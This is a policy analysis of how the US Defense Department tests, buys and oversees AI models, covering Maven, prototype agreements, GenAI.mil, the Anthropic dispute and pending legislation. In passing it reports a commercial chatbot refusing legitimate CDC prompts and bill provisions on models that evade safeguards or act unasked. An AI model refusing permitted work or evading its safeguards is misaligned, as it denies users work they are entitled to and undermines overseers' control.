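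Bloomberg's later reporting complicates that account. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in DoD's internal review listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts this part of Bloomberg's investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings. DoD had not published its review by late October, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether Claude had any part in the strike.

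Crews that rely too much on software can easily miss outdated records. A good operational test would include some outdated records to see whether Maven flags them and whether a hurried crew notices, which testing the model alone would not show.

There appears to be no public report of an independent operational test of Maven as DoD used it in Iran, or of Claude inside it. DOT&E's March 2026 annual report has no entry for Maven among its DoD-wide or Army programs. That report covers the year to September 2025, and DoD may have run classified tests.

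DoD produced the best-known performance figures for Maven. The system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Military Times takes these figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they predate Claude's addition to Maven and may be a poor guide to the current version's performance. They still show that DoD can measure Maven's accuracy and compare it with that of human analysts.

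*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) investigated early military use of AI in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It found that civilian harm rose when the US introduced AI to its targeting, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The rise could have had other causes, and the early system was much simpler than today's. Still, Airwars neither built Maven nor wanted it fielded, which is rare among those who have studied it.

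In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered Maven's transfer from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office by April 8. The transfer was part of making Maven a program of record, which gives it steadier long-term funding. That status alone does not require DOT&E to approve a test plan, but it makes it harder to argue that there is no program to test.

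The office that now owns Maven is not an independent evaluator of it. Three days after the order, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke at Palantir's conference and called Maven's ability to take a user from finding a target to striking it "revolutionary". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September, DoD's AI chief was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Each replacement leaves DoD with fewer alternatives if Maven does badly in a later test.

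### Whether wide commercial use counts as a test

Critics sometimes underrate the case for relying on the market. A model's millions of users will find faults that a small test team would never think to look for. Paying customers complain and can switch to a competitor, so the seller has reason to fix those faults. A government that repeated this work would spend money and time to learn what the seller already knew. Commercial use is probably a better test for crashes, slow responses and faulty billing than anything DoD could arrange.

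Commercial use is a weaker test of how Maven performs in war. Companies that use Palantir's software to track deliveries don't face an enemy trying to hide the trucks, and they find out the software is wrong when a delivery doesn't arrive. A commander who strikes the wrong building may not learn of it for weeks, if ever, so the feedback that improves commercial products is slow or missing in war.

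Good performance at one task also doesn't guarantee good performance at another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark with 2025 figures on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a buyer can't assume that a model popular for writing emails will be reliable at ranking targets. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to them. Commercial users also defer to fluent answers, but usually with less at stake.

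Market testing also covers each product separately. Companies had used Palantir's data software, and the public had used Claude, but neither group had used the two together to plan strikes from classified intelligence. Faults can come from the combination or from the organization using it.

The Army's intelligence system used Palantir software that was already a commercial success when the Army ran limited tests in 2022. The tests indicated that soldiers could not bring in enough intelligence data from the required sources to do their jobs. DOT&E attributed some of the difficulty to the Army's own organization, doctrine and training for managing data, which a survey of Palantir's private customers would not have revealed.

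## The 2025 prototype agreements with four AI companies

In the summer of 2025, DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies were to build prototype AI tools for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting". DoD had obtained Claude in Maven only through Palantir, but under these agreements it dealt directly with the companies that train the models and could ask them for whatever test access it wanted.

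Some of what DoD asked for is public because a news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes all four deals as prototype agreements, and Tillipman identifies Anthropic's as an "other transaction." DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* instead reported that DoD would use indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, which let the government order work as needed and normally fall under the FAR. All four are probably other transactions, since DoD usually uses those for prototypes, but the legal form of the three besides Anthropic's is less certain.

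### What the law counts as a prototype

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype can be a proof of concept, a business process, a demonstration of operational usefulness, or a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Giving an existing chatbot to a planning staff to see whether it helps could easily qualify. The project must also be directly relevant to making DoD's personnel more effective or improving its equipment, but this requirement excludes very little.

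DoD may use the route if a "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project. An AI company with little history of defense work can usually meet this condition by taking part. Otherwise, all the significant participants must be small businesses or nontraditional contractors, outside sources must pay at least a third of the cost, or a senior procurement official must find in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

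Larger agreements need higher approval. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the organization making the award must find that the route is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, an official must find it essential to critical national security objectives, and Congress's defense committees must get 30 days' notice. DoD values each agreement separately, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide for the department's buyers. The four deals had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but at $200 million each, none would have required advance notice to Congress.

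The FAR's standard clauses do not apply to an other transaction unless the parties write them in. The FAR's duty to check on acceptance that a product meets the contract does not apply either. Tillipman adds that the Contract Disputes Act, which governs disputes over ordinary federal contracts, also does not apply. The parties can copy its procedures into their agreement or write their own. Some rules still apply, including federal procurement ethics rules and a duty to hold a competition where practicable.

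The prototype law provides for one kind of outside review. Agreements above $5 million must generally let GAO examine the participants' records until three years after the final payment. But a company is exempt if it had no other agreement in the previous year that gave a government body audit access, and DoD can waive the clause if it explains why to Congress. GAO could use those records to find out what DoD paid for and perhaps what tests the company reported, but it would have no right to test the model.

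### Who decides that a prototype has succeeded

A successful prototype can lead to a much larger contract without a new competition. For that to happen, DoD must have chosen the participants competitively, they must have "successfully completed" the prototype project, and the agreement must provide for follow-on production. Since 2022, DoD has not needed to mention this possibility when it invites companies to apply, so a company that ignored a small pilot may have missed its only chance to compete for the production contract.

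DoD itself decides whether the project succeeded. According to the Defense Acquisition University, the approving official must state in writing that the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the measures of success in the agreement, or produced a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. The official can also declare one part successful while work on the rest continues. For follow-on awards above $100 million, a senior official must confirm that the legal conditions are met and notify Congress at the time of the award.

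The prototype law does not require an independent test before any of these decisions. An official may commission one, and would often be wise to, but can also rely on the company's demonstration and the opinions of staff who tried the tool. The official works for the department that wants the system, and the company helped negotiate the measures of success.

An other transaction does not remove testing requirements that come from other rules. A missile program large enough to need DOT&E's approval of its test plan still needs that approval if DoD pays for part of the work through a prototype agreement. But an agreement to try a general-purpose model in many offices does not by itself create a program that needs DOT&E's approval.

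### What the companies agreed to do

DoD bought advice as well as software. All four companies agreed to brief officials on how their models performed, comment on DoD's strategy for adopting frontier AI, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, DoD could brief the companies on its missions and plans and give them benchmark datasets for military uses.

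Sharing benchmarks with developers can undermine later tests, so DoD's manual on testing AI has testers withhold their own data from the developer. The companies need realistic examples to build anything useful, so sharing them is sensible if DoD keeps another set for itself. Because of the manual's gap on generative AI, the people running the project largely decide whether to take that precaution.

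The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting", which meant predicting the dangers their own future models might pose. DoD reasoned in the contracts that the laboratories know what is coming next and could help it avoid strategic surprise. That is reasonable, since few people outside a laboratory have seen its unreleased models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the laboratories have so far included little evidence in their forecasts and have emphasized risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf considers it a conflict of interest to trust companies to report the risks of their own products.

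Even an honest forecast can't replace testing. DoD might learn from a forecast that next year's model will be better at hacking, but an officer reading a summary of intercepted messages needs to know how often the current model gets such summaries wrong.

OpenAI took on some testing too. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one of its tasks was the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", versions of its models meant for national security work. That description of the models comes from a document that OpenAI and DoD say was only a draft. But the same heading appears in the February 27, 2026 version of the agreement, with all the text beneath it redacted, so OpenAI almost certainly agreed to test its own models for DoD.

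Developers have to test their models to improve them, but it is a problem if nobody else repeats the tests. The law generally bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major weapon, but the law on prototype agreements has no such rule.

### From prototype to classified networks

After the companies signed the agreements, later versions added new deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A related law also lets DoD withhold certain information about "other transactions" from public records requests for five years.

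The February 27 amendment allowed DoD to use OpenAI's services across its classified networks. OpenAI also agreed to place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff use the system. A section titled "System Oversight" is redacted in full, so it could require anything from regular outside testing to a monthly meeting. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their use on classified networks, which may contain one.

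OpenAI's model reached those networks through a change to the prototype agreement, apparently without a separate production contract. If so, nobody had to determine in writing that the prototype had succeeded. The definition of a prototype includes pilots and demonstrations of operational usefulness, so a headquarters could use a model every day while it legally remained a prototype.

### The "minimal refusal rates" wording

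The disputed document, a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, defines the mission models as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, usually on safety grounds. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day.

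OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier DoD draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that DoD had agreed to remove it. A DoD spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether this one was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing DoD confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because DoD needed more time to investigate. A DoD official then suggested that the document might have been a draft, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final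 version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI's own account implies that DoD asked for the wording, but it is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. The document signed on February 6 is evidence that it did, though the two sides could have signed a different text under the same number. Releasing the final version would probably settle the matter. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that has no obvious bearing on what the documents contain.

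The request may have been meant to keep models from refusing legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A military analyst studying nerve agents could have the same trouble with a public chatbot. But Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means a model with few or no safeguards.

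A refusal rate is easy to measure, so contract writers may be tempted to set a goal for it. But it doesn't measure accuracy, and a model that answers every question about a military target may still identify the wrong building. If an agreement sets a goal for refusals and none for accuracy, the developer will have more reason to reduce refusals than to improve accuracy.

### The break with Anthropic

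In the fall of 2025, DoD and Anthropic began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, DoD's chatbot service. DoD wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Hegseth soon extended this demand to every DoD contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that training and testing Claude had convinced the company that the model was not safe for either use.

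On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that DoD would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which the relevant law defines as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks the same day.

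On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the Secretary's legal powers. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty DoD faces when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

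DoD had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

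Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling and the second designation both stand, and the second designation alone keeps Anthropic out of the DoD purchases it covers.

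### Testing terms exist only if someone negotiates them

Tillipman calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract", in which the rules increasingly come from deals between the government and individual companies. Unlike a statute, which Congress debates in public, a deal binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it whenever they agree to. OpenAI and DoD added to the surveillance terms of their February agreement within days, after a public backlash, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on social media.

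Tillipman writes mainly about limits on how the military uses AI, but the argument also applies to testing. If the negotiators leave out a testing clause, the prototype law does not supply one. The company wants the sale and the DoD office wants the tool, so neither has much reason to insist on a test that could delay both. One company might accept thorough outside testing while its competitor accepts none, and both models could end up on the same network.

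OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract clause that requires rigorous testing in realistic environments before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The clause cites a 2023 DoD directive for this requirement, so it may add little to what DoD already had to do. It does not cover a model that only summarizes intelligence for an analyst, and the quoted text does not specify who must carry out the tests.

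OpenAI says that running the safeguards itself lets it "independently verify" that DoD stays within the agreed limits. This check is independent of DoD, but it is run by the company selling the model. It also covers how DoD uses the model rather than how accurate the model is, so a commander could stay within every limit while relying on a model that gets the facts wrong.

Anthropic's lawsuit produced better evidence of outside testing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, and the government did not dispute, that DoD and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. It also cannot alter a model once it is deployed, so each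 update requires new tests and then replacement of the whole model. DoD based its case against Anthropic partly on fears that a model might have hidden biases or that its behavior might drift, but the government did not explain in the record why its own tests would miss these problems.

So evaluators independent of Anthropic did examine Claude, though DoD wanted to use the model and the cloud providers presumably earned money from hosting it. The account comes from evidence that Anthropic submitted, and it does not include the test results. It also doesn't establish whether DoD tests models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same way, or whether DoD would have to keep testing if a future office decided the tests took too long.

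### Research or operations

Prototype agreements attract companies that would not sell to DoD under FAR contracts, and they let DoD try a product before committing to a large purchase. Having four agreements also gave DoD alternatives. Emil Michael, DoD's under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been a mistake to rely on one model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his September 10 estimate that DoD had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. That would have been much harder if DoD had needed to start negotiating with those companies in March.

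The freedom to negotiate could strengthen evaluation. The FAR's limits on demanding a software seller's technical information don't apply to a prototype agreement, so DoD can ask for training data, internal test results or a model without its safeguards. A company that wants the work may agree. The Defense Acquisition University lists flexible data rights among the advantages of these agreements, but warns that the lack of standard procedures can cause problems for inexperienced teams.

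Some research also doesn't need a full operational test. If five analysts try a model on old reports to see whether it saves time, they lose an afternoon if it gives a wrong answer. Requiring months of field testing first would make little sense, because the prototype is itself a test of whether the idea is worth more work.

Speaking to DefenseScoop soon after the awards, Khlaaf agreed that some experimental projects might not require testing or risk assessment. But DoD had said these agreements would address "critical national security challenges", and Khlaaf thought that purpose went beyond research and made an independent assessment necessary. Khlaaf also thought the awards had come too quickly for proper testing beforehand. Even experiments carry risks. If DoD trains a model on secret data, an outsider may be able to extract that data, and small errors in routine paperwork can accumulate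 until they affect a military decision.

Later events mostly support the first part of Khlaaf's objection. Within about eight months, DoD had agreed to put OpenAI's models on classified networks and place the company's engineers with combatant commands, which is hard to describe as research. The court's findings weaken the claim that DoD used these models without assessing them, at least for Claude. But Khlaaf asked for an independent assessment, and tests by the buyer and the companies that host the model only partly meet that standard.

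Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of DoD's Joint AI Center, took a position between DoD's and Khlaaf's. He was happy for staff to experiment, but wanted DoD to see the companies' test results and run its own tests before anyone used the models operationally. He also said DoD could do far more if the companies shared their model weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. When the reporters asked DoD how it had vetted the four models before the awards, an official replied that it would assess their risks during prototyping and declined to give details.

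## GenAI.mil and the rule to deploy new models within 30 days

GenAI.mil is a DoD web service that lets more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. DoD fielded it as office software rather than through a weapons program, so DOT&E had no test plan to approve. The department's manual on testing AI covers only programs and has no procedures for generative models.

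### From one chatbot to three

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits kept Claude off the service. ChatGPT and Grok joined almost nine months after the launch, on August 31, 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

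DoD offers its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can upload files and build custom assistants for repeated tasks, such as filling out travel forms. A mistake on a travel form takes little effort to fix, but a user could just as easily build an assistant that summarizes helicopter maintenance records. DoD would not have to buy anything new, so no contracting officer would have occasion to ask whether anyone had tested the model for that job.

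DoD also uses AI tools to help write the reports that Congress requires, according to Fortune (2026). The number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that AI has greatly shortened the work. Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so an invented figure in one of them could mislead lawmakers.

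DoD's announcements indicate that all three chatbots cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive unclassified data. This security authorization covers where data is stored and who can access it, not whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

In May 2026 DoD announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Kane and Chaudhry count this as a rise from one authorized vendor to eight, although OpenAI had already agreed to such use in February. They write that DoD has not added evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

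### Thirty days from public release

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, Hegseth complained of models that are "months or years old" and ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors (Department of War, 2026). The schedule must allow DoD to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting it is to be a "primary procurement criterion" when DoD buys models.

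The 30 days start when the company releases the model, whether or not anyone in government has seen it before. Security checks, contract changes and any testing must fit into that period. The order does not require DoD to deploy every release, and DoD may still hold back a model that performs badly.

Some useful testing can be done within 30 days. A team with a good set of military questions and known answers could run them through a new model in a day and compare the score with the old model's. The federal court in California found that DoD and outside cloud providers did something like this with each new version of Claude. Operational testing is much harder to finish in 30 days because recruiting typical users and watching them work takes time. The rule therefore favors tests that a computer can run alone. DoD could get more time by asking vendors for access before release, as CAISI does,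 but the strategy contains no such request.

There is a decent argument for the rule. DoD may never have tested the old model properly either, and the new one is often more accurate. Staff who find the official chatbot outdated may paste their work into a better one at home. Hegseth goes further and treats delay as a bigger danger than a model that doesn't quite behave as intended. That may be true for travel forms, but it is harder to accept for a system that helps plan strikes, and the strategy applies the same deadline to both.

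Kane and Chaudhry think that rushed evaluation could slow adoption. If nobody has identified where a model fails, its users will discover the failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. Users could also fail to notice the errors and go on trusting the model.

Hegseth also ordered the office to track how fast DoD deploys AI, how much people use it and how much it affects their missions. Usage and mission impact will largely decide which tools get money. Usage is a poor measure of quality, because people can be happy with a tool whose mistakes are hard to see. Mission impact might be a better measure if the office counts the harm done by errors. The only benchmark the strategy orders for the models themselves is for "objectivity", meant to screen out models with ideological tuning.

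DoD has struggled to keep to its own timetable. The strategy created seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, and gave each six months to hold a first demonstration with users. Kane and Chaudhry report that DoD missed the July deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. The long wait for ChatGPT and Grok also suggests that DoD was still not meeting its 30-day target in August, though adding a new vendor takes more work than updating a model DoD already has.

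### Waivers and "any lawful use"

The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that DoD must eliminate, along with security authorizations, contracting and hiring rules. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said DoD now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

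The board can't waive DOT&E's approval of a major weapon's test plan, because Congress requires that approval by law. But the manual on testing AI is DoD's own policy, so the board presumably could waive its requirements, including the rule that testers withhold their data from the developer. This hardly affects GenAI.mil, since the manual doesn't cover it. Waivers could affect an AI system on the middle tier more, because much of its testing is required only by policy.

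Michael's office runs the board. It has also supervised the Chief Digital and AI Office since August 2025, according to GAO's October 14, 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. One under secretary therefore oversees both the office that has to meet the 30-day deadline and the board that can remove tests that would keep that office from meeting it.

The strategy does not require the board to tell Congress what it waives. By contrast, the defense act of December 2025 requires DoD to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons and to give its reasons in an unclassified notice (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

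Many of the barriers should probably be removed. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. They object that DoD removed old procedures for AI without building the capacity to replace them.

Hegseth also gave DoD 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language stops vendors from forbidding lawful uses. DoD can reasonably object to letting a supplier decide what the military may do, but vendors sometimes base restrictions on what they learned in testing, as Anthropic said of its last two restrictions. Without such restrictions, DoD has to find out for itself which lawful uses a model is good enough for.

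### Assurance in Memorandum 11

In June 2026 President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave DoD and those agencies 120 days to change their procurement so that they could quickly take on the most advanced models from several vendors. Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deployment deadline to the memorandum, but the public text has none. The 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's strategy. (Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could contain a deadline of its own.)

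The memorandum gives testing more prominence than the strategy does. Assurance is one of its four "pillars", alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Robustness here includes performing well outside the conditions a system was built for, and a chatbot with 3 million potential users will often be used in such conditions.

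Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. They are partly right. The memorandum does require the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the NSA, to draw up standard test methods with the Director of National Intelligence. The same three officials must also write a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance. But the memorandum does not specify who must apply the methods to a particular model before staff start using it, or who could stop a deployment if the results were bad.

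Both documents were due on October 3, 2026. White House officials review them before publication, so both could have been submitted on time even if neither has been published.

The White House probably had Anthropic in mind when it wrote one provision that could also help testers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers need to know that the model in use is still the one that passed the test, and under this provision a company could not replace it without the government's approval.

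### Section 1533 and its calendar

Congress took a slower approach. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act tells DoD to set up a team that will write one framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets these dates:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | DoD sets up the team |
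| January 1, 2027 | DoD names lead organizations for different areas of AI use |
| June 1, 2027 | The team finishes the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | DoD finishes assessing its major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | The team ends, and a successor takes over |

Hegseth's strategy came out 508 days before the framework is due, which is enough time for 16 full 30-day deployment windows. By the time DoD must finish its first assessments, 24 windows will have passed. These are not counts of models, because vendors don't release one every 30 days. But with several vendors on GenAI.mil, each releasing more than one model a year, DoD could easily replace every model on the service before anyone has to assess them under the framework.

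It is not clear whether the team exists yet. Basumallik and colleagues discussed the June 1 deadline in July but didn't report whether DoD had met it. DoD must brief Congress's defense committees within 30 days of setting up the team, but it doesn't have to announce anything publicly, so a lack of news would be only weak evidence that the team doesn't exist.

The framework must contain performance standards, testing procedures and rules on how often to revalidate models. It must also let DoD rely on assessments by other agencies, which could save a lot of work if CAISI has already tested the same model. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They find this understandable, since a standard written into law in 2025 might be outdated by 2027.

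The team is not independent of the people who want the models. The Chief Digital and AI Officer heads it and must also arrange deployment of new models within 30 days. Its members include information officers, AI officers and the officials who run acquisition for the military departments. DOT&E is not a listed member, though the Secretary can add it. Congress also made "enablement" of rapid procurement part of the team's purpose. The team could write good tests, but its head will be under pressure to keep them short.

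The duty to assess covers only "major" AI systems. A major system has at least 500 DoD users a year, supports military operations or the department's other work, and is part of, or materially affects, an information system where a security breach would do serious harm. GenAI.mil almost certainly qualifies. This definition covers cheap software that many people use, which a cost threshold misses.

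The user threshold excludes software that few people use. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available only to a small group. A tool that 40 planners use to choose targets, for example, would fall below the threshold. Systems still in research are also exempt. Congress could have set a second threshold based on what a system does, so that a targeting tool would count however few people used it.

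Other parts of the same act deal with security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). DoD must write a policy to protect all its AI from threats such as poisoned data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Secretary must also submit a certification to Congress before eliminating certain cyber "red teams", which attack DoD's systems in operational tests.

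### Seven empty posts

DoD already has an office that promotes AI assessment, testing and monitoring across the department, the Responsible AI Division within the Chief Digital and AI Office. As of February 2026, the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

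The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that four parts of DoD told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

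GAO also asked 10 parts of DoD about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents knew of no requirements for their system that matched DoD's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system's output after deployment, and four said their offices had not identified any operational risks. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models, and the Marine Corps could not get DoD's responsible-AI tools on classified systems.

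The survey can't show how common these problems are, since DoD had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The survey also took place in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. The staffing figures are more recent, and more worrying because they describe the office just as DoD was trying to give AI to everyone.

Filling the seven posts would not give DoD independent evaluation, because the division belongs to the office that has to deploy the models, and officials say its job includes speeding up adoption and streamlining rules. The separate parts of DoD do most of the work themselves, but the department still needs people somewhere who know how to test a language model, and three is very few for a department of 3 million. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. DoD agreed to both, but there is no completion date.

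### What vendors would have to report

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward a bill on the companies that sell DoD its most advanced AI. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), it would apply to companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. DoD would have 180 days to write the rules.

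The companies would have to describe their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was accurate and complete. They would also have to report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

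The duties would only require a company to tell DoD what it had found in its own model, although Vincent describes this as continuous vetting by DoD. No outsider would have to look for problems the company had missed, and a company that tested less would have less to report. The seven-day limit also depends on the company's judgment, because it starts only when the company learns that a problem is material.

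Reports can still reveal problems that tests can't, such as an employee copying a model's weights onto a laptop. A report of odd behavior in one customer's system could also help DoD's testers decide what to look for in theirs. But DoD would learn little from reports about how often the model misreads a supply request, unless the company considered that a material vulnerability. If a company delivered a new model every 30 days, three could arrive between one certification and the next.

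It is not entirely clear which companies would meet the $100 million reporting threshold. The four 2025 prototype agreements each had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most DoD can spend. If the final rules counted only money spent, some of the companies with these agreements might fall below the threshold.

The bill is harder to apply to models inside other companies' products. Claude ran inside Maven, but DoD's contract for Maven was with Palantir. If the bill counts only a company's own deals with DoD, Palantir would have to report once its AI deals were large enough, but could pass on only what the developer chose to tell it. A developer with no large DoD deal of its own might not have to report at all. Openly downloadable models are harder still, because a contractor can build one into its product without any agreement with the developer. Whether these cases require reports could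 depend on the bill's other conditions or DoD's rules. Requiring the main contractor to get the same reports from its suppliers would close most of the gap.

A broader bill that Gillibrand introduced earlier in 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has the same 72-hour and seven-day limits. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, it would also require an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to give written approval before operational use of "high-consequence" AI, including systems that support lethal targeting. Although this approval is not itself a test, the official has a good reason to ask for test results before signing.

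### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization act almost every year, so that act is the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law. Banks told Fox that he had worked on the reporting requirement in the defense bill. Representative Jackson of Texas offered a milder version in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have DoD give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats.

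By July both chambers had drafts with AI provisions. Basumallik and colleagues list measures on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within DoD, on using AI agents at scale, and on competition in AI procurement. Both drafts also cover autonomous weapons. The House draft would give DoD a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the human commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft sets out much more of the policy in the bill itself.

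None of the measures they describe would require an outside test of a general-purpose chatbot before DoD gives it to staff. Incident reporting comes closest because it would at least create a record of failures, but it starts only after people are using the system.

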